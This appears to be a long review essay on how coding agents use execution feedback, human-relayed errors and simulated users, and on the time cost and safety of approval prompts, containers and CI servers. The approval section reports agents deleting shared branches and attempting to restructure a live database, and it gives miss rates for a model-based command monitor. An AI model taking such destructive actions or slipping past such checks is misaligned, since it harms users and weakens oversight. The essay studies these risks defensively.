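An agent can't reliably replace these tests by reading its patch, even if it can see the official fix. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to judge patches without running them, by searching the project and comparing each patch with the official fix, which a user with a new bug wouldn't have. Given one correct and one incorrect patch for an issue in SWE-bench Verified, the model rated the correct one higher about 81% of the time. It did so 72% of the time on a second set of issues in several languages.

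### Working out the expected result before testing

Liu and colleagues' own agent, DeskCheck, tries to improve both the patch and the tests by making the model reason about what the code will do. It is named after desk checking, in which a programmer traces a program by hand with specific inputs. DeskCheck first traces likely paths through the project to find the fault, without running a test to reproduce it. It then writes a patch, traces the patch on a few inputs, and checks it against each requirement in the issue.

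DeskCheck writes tests only after this. Before writing them, it lists ordinary and unusual inputs and works out the correct output for each. For the catalogue function, the inputs included "dvd", and the resulting test exposed the fault. DeskCheck runs the new tests along with any suitable existing ones and repairs the patch if any test fails.

Liu and colleagues measured how much each stage contributed, using MiniMax-M3 on 100 SWE-bench Pro issues. They started with a version without the explicit reasoning and added it one stage at a time.

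| Reasoning added | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 53 |
| Tracing the code to find the fault | 56 |
| Working through the first patch | 58 |
| Checking each requirement | 61 |
| Working out expected results before writing tests | 68 |

All five versions wrote and ran tests, so the table doesn't compare reasoning with execution. The last step, from 61% to 68%, suggests that execution is more useful when the agent first works out what the program should return. This fits the results for self-written tests on HumanEval, where models damaged correct programs because their tests expected wrong answers. But agents vary so much between runs that seven issues is a small difference for a single model, and the earlier steps of two or three issues could easily be noise.

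The results on all 731 issues are stronger evidence for the method as a whole. Compared with mini-SWE-agent, DeskCheck raised MiniMax-M3's score from 54.7% to 65.3% and GPT-5.6-Luna's from 53.1% to 59.4%. Compared with Claude Code, it raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 42.8% to 51.2%. It cost 2 to 28 cents more per issue. These gains of 6 to 11 points are similar in size to the average loss of 7.1 points when Zeng and colleagues removed the prepared environment, although the experiments used different models and can't be compared exactly.

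In some cases, reasoning replaced a test that the agent could not get to work. One issue asked for a function that raises an error when a program's parent process calls it. With mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 spent 14 steps trying to set up a multi-process test, gave up, and submitted a patch with the wrong condition. With DeskCheck, it first wrote the same patch, then traced what would happen in the parent process, found that no error would occur, and corrected the condition.

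Reasoning also worked well for finding the code to change. On 107 Python issues, Liu and colleagues compared DeskCheck with *SWE-Doctor* (2026), a system that runs many tests to reproduce a bug and passes a diagnosis to another agent. With MiniMax-M3, DeskCheck identified 69% of the functions that the official fix changed before any patch existed, while SWE-Doctor's diagnosis identified 18%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the figures were 67% and 28%.

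That comparison overstates DeskCheck's advantage, because a diagnosis can point to the main fault without listing every function that needs a change. In the final patches, the two systems were much closer, at 65% and 64% for DeskCheck and 63% and 59% for SWE-Doctor. SWE-Doctor ran an average of 12.6 reproduction tests per issue with one model and 43.4 with the other, but solved only two or three more of the 107 issues than mini-SWE-agent. DeskCheck solved 17 more issues than mini-SWE-agent when both used MiniMax-M3, and 10 more when both used GPT-5.6-Luna.

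## Experiments in which a person supplies the feedback

In a human relay, the person running the code can paste the raw error message, describe the symptom, or explain what they think went wrong. For the faulty median function, the symptom might be "it's wrong for some lists", and the explanation might be "you return the upper middle value instead of averaging the two".

If the person pastes the whole error message, the model gets the same text as in an automatic repair loop, so it should repair the program equally well, though the repair will come later. But people leave things out. Someone who copies only the line `assert 3 == 2.5` omits the list that caused the failure, and someone who writes "it's wrong for some lists" omits the values 3 and 2.5 too. A person's explanation can include information that no error message contains, but it can also be wrong.

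### Explanations written by programmers

Olausson and colleagues, who found at most modest gains from repair in equal-budget experiments, also tested whether GPT-4 repaired its programs better when a person explained the bug. Sixteen participants wrote 80 explanations for 40 failed programs, with two people covering each program. GPT-4 attempted 25 repairs from each explanation. For comparison, it also worked from two of its own explanations per program. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed the tests.

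| Difficulty | GPT-4's explanations | People's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 33.3 | 52.6 |

GPT-4 wrote its explanations from the error messages, so the 19-point gain measures what human judgement added to the raw output. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly wrong, compared with 7 of the participants'. Participants also suggested large changes, such as switching to a different algorithm, slightly more often than GPT-4 did. Only two of the participants' explanations contained more than one line of code, so GPT-4 was rarely just copying a solution.

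The experiment used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now an old model. A current model would probably solve most of these problems at the first attempt and explain its remaining errors better, so the gap is likely to be smaller today. Nobody recorded how long the participants took to write their explanations, but each wrote five on average in a study meant to take about an hour, which suggests roughly ten minutes per explanation.

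A more recent study with real users, *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026), reports that its method for helping people check generated code raised pass@1. It compared ways of involving a person, so it adds no new evidence on how human explanations compare with model explanations. Some repairs failed even when the person's comment was correct, because they needed coordinated edits in several places and the model did not apply the comment properly.

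### Comments from simulated users

Collecting comments from people is slow and expensive, so most studies have a language model play the person. An early example, *MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested 20 models on 586 problems, 136 of them programming tasks. Each model had up to five turns, could run Python code, and could propose two solutions. In one condition, the simulated user only told the model when an answer was wrong. In the other, GPT-4 also commented on the model's work. Because the models could run code in both conditions, the difference in results shows how much the comments helped beyond running the code.

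On the programming tasks, the comments raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 29.4% to 39.0% and Claude 2's from 36.8% to 47.1%. GPT-4's rate fell from 59.6% to 56.6% when it received its own comments. Across all the tasks, comments added 2 to 17 points for most models, and each extra turn with the Python interpreter added about 1 to 8 points. These gains are probably larger than they would be on ordinary problems, because the team removed problems that GPT-3.5 could finish within two turns.

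Comments from other models sometimes lowered scores. GPT-3.5 lost 10.4 points with comments from another version of GPT-3.5 and 14.0 with comments from a Llama 2 chat model. But it gained 3.2 points with comments from a CodeLlama model that was much worse at solving the problems itself, so a model's skill at solving problems did not reliably predict whether its comments would help.

Wang and colleagues also had people write some of the comments. GPT-3.5 solved 32.7% of the problems with a human comment and 33.6% with one from GPT-4. In Olausson and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people gave far better feedback than GPT-4. The results probably differ because GPT-4 was explaining its own failures in Olausson's trial but helping a weaker model in Wang's, where most of the problems were not about code.

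### When a comment is worse than "the code is wrong"

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, compared the kinds of content more directly. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, faulty Python programs with one of six kinds of feedback and allowed one repair attempt. GPT-4o mini wrote the reviewers' comments. The table shows the average percentage of successful repairs.

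| Feedback | Repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| Reviewer who has not seen the correct program | 48.8 |
| Static analysis warnings | 49.2 |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1 |
| Test output | 57.9 |
| Reviewer who has seen the correct program | 62.9 |
| Test output, warnings, the bare statement and the informed reviewer | 63.6 |

The uninformed reviewer, GPT-4o mini, resembles a colleague who reads the code and guesses at the bug. Its feedback did worse than just saying that the code was wrong. GPT-4o mini is weaker than most of the models that received its feedback, so its guesses may often have been worse than theirs. A person who isn't sure of the cause would probably do better to paste the test output without adding a theory.

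Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of the first version of this experiment and found the same order of results. GPT-4o repaired 50.2% of the programs when given simulated human comments, 57.5% when given the bare statement and 60.4% when given test output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 56.0%, 62.5% and 66.6%, respectively.

The advantage of test output depended on the task. On HumanEval's self-contained functions, GPT-4o did no better with test output (78.7%) than with the bare statement (79.3%), much like the small models in Verma's experiment. On functions taken from real projects, test output raised its score from 35.7% to 42.1%. So pasting the full message probably matters more for project code than for short exercises.

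Test output had no clear advantage in a small Java experiment with GPT-4o mini. The tests checked only whether a condition was true, so a failure would not normally show the returned and expected values as pytest does. Lalonde and colleagues suggest that such differences in detail may explain the result. They also used a language model to insert the bugs, which may have made the bugs easier to repair.

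### Comments combined with test results

A person can also send both the test output and a comment. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine combinations of feedback on 1,140 Python tasks, with up to ten rounds per task. Every combination included compiler messages, along with results from none, some or all of the tests. GPT-4o played the person, either as a novice who mostly restated the errors or as an expert who could compare the program with the correct solution. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at any point in the ten rounds.

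| Feedback besides compiler messages | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Qwen1.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program, no feedback at all | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| None | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Some tests | 60.3 | 60.5 | 56.2 | 37.7 | 41.1 |
| All tests | 70.5 | 67.6 | 64.8 | 37.5 | 45.3 |
| Novice | 46.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 | 35.2 | 32.0 |
| Novice, some tests | 61.9 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
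| Novice, all tests | 72.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 48.2 | 54.3 |
| Expert | 89.7 | 82.3 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 75.9 |
| Expert, some tests | 91.1 | 84.9 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 61.8 |
| Expert, all tests | 92.5 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 83.1 | 57.1 |

Compiler messages alone didn't help because nearly every Python program compiled. Without test results, the novice also had nothing to report, so that row doesn't show that a real beginner's comments would be useless.

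Once test results were available, restating them in plain words barely helped GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it raised DeepSeek-Coder's score from 37.5% to 48.2%. Raw test output may be hard for weak models to use. But GPT-4o, which wrote the "novice" comments, is much more capable than DeepSeek-Coder, so the comments may have contained insights that a real novice would not have.

The gains in the expert rows are weaker evidence for human help than they appear, because the simulated expert had access to the correct solution. A real programmer who already had it would not need the assistant. GPT-4o rose from 50.8% to 82.3% with comments from a simulated expert that was also GPT-4o, so the expert's advantage came from access to the solution rather than greater skill. Han and colleagues checked that the comments did not leak the solution's code, but a comment can describe a solution without quoting it.

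More feedback was not always better either. Adding all the test results to the expert's comments lowered Qwen1.5 32B's score by almost 19 points. In related experiments, *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025) attributes such losses to models using feedback badly rather than ignoring it, since the models did change their programs in response. Paragraph-long comments changed the outcome of 21.8% of test cases on average.

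### How simulated users differ from real ones

Real users often complain about things other than failed tests. *PersonaForge* (2026) analyses real sessions with tool-using assistants and finds that users pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. The most common complaint was that the assistant had lost track of the context (about 7,000 cases), compared with about 2,100 cases for a wrong approach and 1,900 for formatting. Simulated users tend to be wordy and too cooperative unless researchers control for this.

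Simulations also sometimes miss what people want. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated corrections with 357 real ones from five AI researchers. The simulated correction identified the preference behind the real one about two-thirds of the time. To estimate accuracy when a person relays the output, we also need to know how often people misread it, copy only part of it or give up. Simulations that supply complete error messages and continue commenting for ten rounds cannot show that.

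### Programmers who ran the code themselves

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) observed 243 people, mostly students, solving short Python tasks in a web editor for 35 minutes. One group had no AI help. The others had either autocompletion or a chat window, with models ranging from CodeLlama 7B to GPT-4o. Participants ran and tested the code themselves. The chat model received the task description and error messages only if the participant typed them in.

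People without AI help averaged 400 seconds per task. GPT-3.5 saved 78 seconds, CodeLlama 34B saved 64 and GPT-4o saved 60, but only the saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. CodeLlama 7B added 10 seconds. No model significantly changed how many tasks people completed. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that 35 minutes was too short for a difference to appear.

The models' benchmark scores predicted the order of their users' speeds better than the size of the differences. On HumanEval, the chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8.3% faster, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o's users were no faster than GPT-3.5's, although the team added the GPT-4o group later and did not assign people to it at random.

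A programmer who tests and corrects the code can make up for some of a weaker model's mistakes, which may be one reason the differences shrank. No assistant ran its own code, so the study can't show how much relaying information through a person reduced accuracy or added time. Participants did complain about the relaying, and some wanted the chat to include their current code, the latest error and the failing test automatically.

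### Confirming the expected behaviour

A person can say what the program should do instead of reporting errors. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, which has a model write many programs and tests for the same request. The system runs every test on every program and finds the test that divides the programs most evenly between passing and failing. It then asks the person whether that test is right.

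If half the candidate median functions return 3 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2 and half return 2.5, TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether the result should be 3. Answering "no" eliminates the functions that return 3. A machine still has to run the code, but the user never has to run it or interpret an error message.

Fifteen programmers tried three versions of the system. Nine of them worked or studied at universities, although *Intent Formalization* (2026) later described the group as professional developers. In each task, the programmers had to find the correct program among five suggestions or say that none was correct. They could run the code in every version.

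| Version | Correct judgements (%) | Average time (seconds) | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five suggestions, no questions | 40 | 328 | 45.5 |
| Person accepts or rejects two tests | 84 | 284 | 28.0 |
| Person supplies the expected outputs | 64 | 254 | 29.5 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% and the differences in time were not. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When TiCoder showed participants a test with the list 1, 2, 4, 6 and the correct answer 0, everyone accepted it. When they had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. A wrong answer makes the system discard every correct program. The study also used tests chosen to eliminate one or two of the five suggestions, and such tests aren't guaranteed to be available in a real session.

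To test the method on whole benchmarks, Fakhoury and colleagues used the correct program to answer the questions. One accept-or-reject answer raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67.1% to 81.6% on MBPP and from 60.7% to 76.1% on HumanEval. Four more answers added only two or three points. The paper also reports an average gain of about 46 points for the version that collects expected outputs, but the gains in its detailed results average 33.5 points. Real users who make mistakes would gain less.

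In another comparison, GPT-4 received all the benchmark's tests in its prompt but could not run them. It solved 80.9% of MBPP and 70.4% of HumanEval, less than TiCoder did with one answer from the user. Running the programs therefore seems to have helped in a way that reading the tests did not, though TiCoder also had 100 programs to choose from.

### Accuracy over long conversations

Relaying feedback through a chat also makes the conversation longer, and models often do worse when they receive a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39%. The table shows four models' scores on the Python tasks.

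| Model | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| o3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.0 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

When all the pieces came in one message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instruction, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed at missing details, proposed full solutions too early, and then relied too heavily on their earlier wrong answers. They tested models from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

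These results don't apply directly to relayed errors, because the simulated user added requirements but never reported that a program had failed. When the request is complete from the start and later messages contain only test results, more turns usually help, as in Han and colleagues' experiment. However, relying on an earlier wrong answer is much the same problem as the anchoring that Verma and Gu and colleagues found in repair loops.

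In real conversations, a user's message often contains both an error and a new requirement. For example, a user may notice only after a failed run that they wanted the lower middle value for lists of even length. Repeating all the requirements helps somewhat in such cases. Averaged over four kinds of task, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when it received one piece of the instruction per turn, 76.6% when a final message restated all the pieces, and 93.0% when it received the original instruction. Starting a new chat with the complete request may therefore work better than sending another correction. An ordinary chat keeps every failed version in the prompt, whereas an automatic loop can avoid some of this build-up by leaving earlier attempts out, as Arimbur's did.

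## Developers who run the code themselves: field data and time costs

In the experiments with simulated users, the model usually received complete error messages for several rounds. Real developers often report less and stop sooner. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent between September 2024 and March 2026 to Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two assistants built into code editors. The developers had saved their chats in public repositories, and GPT-5 mini sorted the messages by purpose.

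About 24% of the messages reported a failure. Developers pasted an error log in 8.8% of all messages, described the symptom in their own words in 14.8%, and said that an earlier fix had failed in 3.8%, with some overlap. So about 63% of the failure reports contained no log. Sometimes there was probably no log to paste, as when one developer wrote that a table didn't update until they refreshed, a fault that may produce no error message. Others wrote little more than "still stuck", which gives the model almost no information about the latest run.

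People using a chat-only assistant probably have to paste more than this, because Cursor and Copilot could often run commands themselves. Errors that they found and fixed without the developer's help never appeared in the developer's messages.

### How many turns follow

Most conversations are short. In Tang and colleagues' data, the median session contained three messages from the developer. In *Developer-LLM Conversations*, Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025) examined 587,568 coding conversations with ChatGPT models on a public chat service. Of these, 81% consisted of one request and one answer, and only 3% reached ten turns. A log that ends after one answer doesn't show whether the code worked, or whether the person fixed it or gave up.

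A long conversation may contain a series of new tasks rather than repeated attempts to fix a wrong answer. Zhong and colleagues labelled the reasons for follow-up messages in conversations about automating business tools, the topic with the longest conversations. Three switches to a new task in a row made up 16% of three-step sequences, while three wrong answers in a row made up 1.9%.

Further turns did not reliably improve the code. In Python conversations that stayed on one task for at least five turns, the share of answers with an undefined variable rose from 23.5% to 32.8%, while the share with import errors fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. These figures come from a static checker, which did not run the programs. Some of the increase in undefined variables may be an artefact, because later answers often contain only the changed lines and use variables defined in earlier ones.

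Zhong and colleagues also sampled 383 cases in which a syntax error disappeared from one answer to the next. In 23% of them, the user had pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix, and in 11% the user had asked for the full program. The sample contains only successes, so it can't show which kind of message works best.

### What developers leave out

*DevGPT* (2023) is a collection of ChatGPT conversations that developers shared by public link. *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee, 2025) examines 433 of these conversations, taken from GitHub issue threads, for gaps in the developers' messages. The most common gap was missing context, such as the developer's goal, earlier attempts, the code or the error log. Other messages omitted technical details such as software versions, gave unclear instructions, or mixed several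 problems.

In issues that were still open, 44.6% of the messages had a gap, compared with 12.6% in closed issues. Closure is a rough measure of success, since an issue can close for reasons unrelated to the chat. A difficult bug is also both harder to describe and slower to fix. However, *Why Do Developers Engage with ChatGPT in Issue-Tracker?* (2024) also traces dissatisfaction with ChatGPT's debugging answers to missing context.

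Even a complete error message may not show what caused a bug. *ChatDBG* (2024) compares a model's explanations of bugs with and without access to a debugger. Without it, the model gets what a user would typically paste into a chat, which is the basic error and the stack trace (the list of function calls in progress when the program failed). With it, the model can also run debugger commands, for example to print a variable. A more detailed stack trace helped with some crashes but did little for many logic errors, because the faulty step had finished before the program failed. The model issued up to 12 debugger commands per run. If a person had to run them and paste back the results, each command could add another message and wait.

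### How often the chat solves the problem

In *What Makes ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2025) assessed 686 ChatGPT conversations shared in issue threads. They counted a conversation as helpful if developers in the thread then praised it, reacted with an approving emoji, explored its ideas further or used its suggestion in the project. By this standard, 62% of the conversations were helpful, as were 66% of those about finding and fixing bugs. The helpful conversations were shorter on average.

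These percentages could be too low or too high. Of the 258 conversations counted as unhelpful, 101 contained suggested code but left no trace the team could find, so some may have helped without anyone mentioning it. But developers had chosen to share all these conversations, so the sample probably favours the better ones. A conversation could also count as helpful for offering a useful idea, even if it contained no correct code.

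In the debugging study *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), about half of the prompts contained output from the programming tools. That share is far higher than in Tang and colleagues' everyday sessions, probably because every task in the debugging study involved a bug. Programmers sent an average of 2.8 prompts on tasks they solved and 3.6 on tasks they didn't, possibly because the unsolved tasks had harder bugs.

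### Field comparisons of autocompletion and agents

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how the output of more than 100,000 GitHub developers changed when they adopted AI tools. They matched each developer with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Autocompletion raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. The increase reached 140% once developers also used agents they supervised in real time, and 180% with agents that worked alone.

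Releases, the versions of a program that developers publish, rose by only 30% with all three kinds of tool. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. Their estimates imply that more code is a poor substitute for this work. In their model, if 1% more code at first raises the output of the next stage by 0.5%, then even unlimited code would raise that output by only about 26%. More accurate code could therefore have little effect on releases unless it also reduced the time people spend on review.

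Neither outcome measures accuracy directly. For example, a developer who commits three failed fixes and then a working one has made four commits. The study also has no separate category for chat assistants, so it can't be used to compare an agent with a developer who runs the code and reports the result back to the assistant.

Agents also differ from autocompletion in many ways besides running code. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists agents released between March 2024 and July 2025, including Devin, Cursor's agent and Claude Code. All can search a project, edit it and run its code. Because developers gained these abilities together, adoption data can't separate their effects. The models also improved over the same period, and Demirer and colleagues found that the effects followed major model launches.

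Suproteem Sarkar's 2025 study of Cursor has a similar limitation. It used the November 2024 release of Cursor's agent as a natural experiment, with data from 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Organisations merged 39% more pull requests after the release, according to Plushcap's summary. A merged pull request is a proposed change that the project has accepted, so this measure is closer to accuracy than a count of commits.

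Cursor also reports that the share of merged changes that developers later reversed did not change significantly, and that the rate of bug fixes fell slightly. The additional changes were not obviously worse, although the reversal rate only includes faults that somebody noticed and chose to undo. The agent could also search the code and browse documentation, so the 39% doesn't isolate the effect of running code.

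Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which agentic tools made experienced developers 19% less productive.

### A controlled comparison of Copilot and an agent

*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of working more directly. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot were each given one type of task and had 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with OpenHands. Some students worked on bugs or new features in real projects, and others collected and analysed data from the internet. The students ran all the code themselves when using Copilot, while OpenHands ran its own.

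Students completed 25% of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands, a statistically significant difference. Correct solutions took an average of 25.1 minutes of the student's time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with OpenHands, but the OpenHands average rises to 27.9 minutes when the agent's working time is included.

Part of the time saving came from OpenHands running the code itself. Copilot users had to install the right Python version and libraries before they could test anything, which one student said took about eight minutes. OpenHands users rarely had to discuss the set-up. But OpenHands could also search the project and browse the web, and nobody completed either data-analysis task with Copilot, so faster feedback accounts for only part of the 35-point difference. The size of that difference is also uncertain because there were only 20 participants.

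### The time cost of a human relay

When a developer runs the code and reports the result to the agent, the added time is the number of test runs multiplied by the turnaround for each. Lin and colleagues counted about nine runs per issue for Claude Code and three for Codex when the agents had unrestricted access. None of these field studies measured how long a developer takes to run the code, copy the result and send it back, so the table assumes three minutes.

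| Per issue | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | about 9 | about 3 |
| Agent's total time when it runs its own tests | 17–21 minutes | 10–12 minutes |
| Time added by relaying every run | 27 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time added by relaying only the first two | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

Over 100 issues, relaying every run would take 45 hours for Claude Code and 15 hours for Codex. Relaying two runs per issue would take 10 hours with either agent. These totals depend on the assumed time per run. At one minute per run, Claude Code's nine runs per issue would add nine minutes, but if the developer is busy elsewhere and takes 15 minutes to answer each time, they would add more than two hours.

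For short programs, two rounds may be enough because the first two repairs produced most of the gain. The person then has to run the code a third time to test the second repair, but they only need to report the result if it fails.

An agent's first two runs may not be the most useful. Early runs often reproduce the bug, and only about five of Claude Code's nine runs gave a clear pass or fail. Between one and two of the others stopped because of missing software or similar set-up errors, which a developer with a working installation could avoid. The developer might do better to relay one run that reproduces the bug and one that tests the patch. The model could also put several checks into one script, so each relay returns more information.

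Whether relaying is worth the time also depends on how much accuracy it adds, which varies by model. Claude Code solved 131 of Lin and colleagues' 200 issues with execution and 127 without. If that difference is real, which the experiment could not establish, relaying nine runs for each of the 200 issues would take 90 hours and solve four more, or about 22 hours per additional issue. For a model that loses ten percentage points without execution, as some open models did, the figure would be 4.5 hours if it also needed nine runs per issue.

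### Approving each command

An organisation that wants neither a human relay nor an agent that can run anything can have the agent propose each command and wait for a person to accept it. The software then runs the command and returns the full output, so the verdict, the diagnosis and any observations all reach the model. This removes the need to copy anything, though someone still has to stay nearby. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that users could not start a large task and walk away.

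An approved command can still do whatever the user's account allows. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared repository. In another, an agent tried to restructure a live database. Approval prevents such damage only if the person reads the command and recognises the danger.

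People often approve a coding tool's requests to run commands without checking them carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to use the tool and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

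Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, which may have made them less careful. But they could catch several times as many dangerous commands on real projects and still miss many. Users also start 25% of interactive sessions with the permission checks switched off.

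The automatic check is another language model, which reviews commands before they run. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it let 17% through. It became the default on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

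### A disposable container without network access

A container is a sandbox with its own files and installed software. The agent can run anything inside it, and the organisation deletes the container afterwards. Running code there still gives the model verdicts, diagnoses and observations about whatever is inside, such as the installed version of a library, but it doesn't show how an outside service responds.

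If the isolation holds, a command that deletes every file destroys only a temporary copy, and the code can't send data to an outside address. The agent can still change any folder on the user's computer that the container has write access to. Test output also goes back to the model, so any confidential data in it may reach the company that hosts the model. And a harmful patch can cause damage after someone accepts it and runs it elsewhere.

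The main burden is preparation. Lin and colleagues point out that an organisation has to maintain a tested environment for every project and release. If the environment lacks the project's dependencies, the agent loses much of the feedback, as the agents in Zeng and colleagues' bare system did. Anthropic describes isolated environments of this kind as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

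A container prevents careless approval as long as the agent never needs to leave it. If the agent regularly asks for network access, the user again has to approve frequent requests, and each one now concerns a riskier action.

### Automated project tests

Many projects already run a fixed set of tests whenever someone proposes a change. An organisation can let a model submit a patch and have a separate server run these tests and return the results. The results show whether the patch passed and, if they include the full log, what went wrong. The model can't run other commands to investigate, and it gets feedback only on what the existing tests cover.

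In this arrangement, no one has to relay the results, but they may take longer than three minutes. Lin and colleagues note that a full test suite can take several minutes to hours. A model that submits a patch for each small experiment would wait a long time, so it has more reason to check its work by reading the code first.

Running the tests also runs the model's code. A faulty patch could expose any passwords on the server or alter any live systems the server can reach. A model that can edit the test files can in effect run any command by writing it into a test. The server therefore needs the same isolation as a disposable container, and the model should not be able to change the settings that control what runs.

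GitHub's Copilot coding agent combines several of these arrangements. According to Demirer and colleagues, it works and runs tests on a virtual machine in the cloud, then submits its changes as a draft pull request. A developer reviews the patch and decides whether to merge it. Developers may pay more attention to one decision about a whole patch than to dozens about single commands. The 39% rejection rate for plans is some evidence for this, but a plan is much shorter than most patches. Anthropic's experiment tested only how well people review commands, so it can't show how many faults they would miss in a patch.
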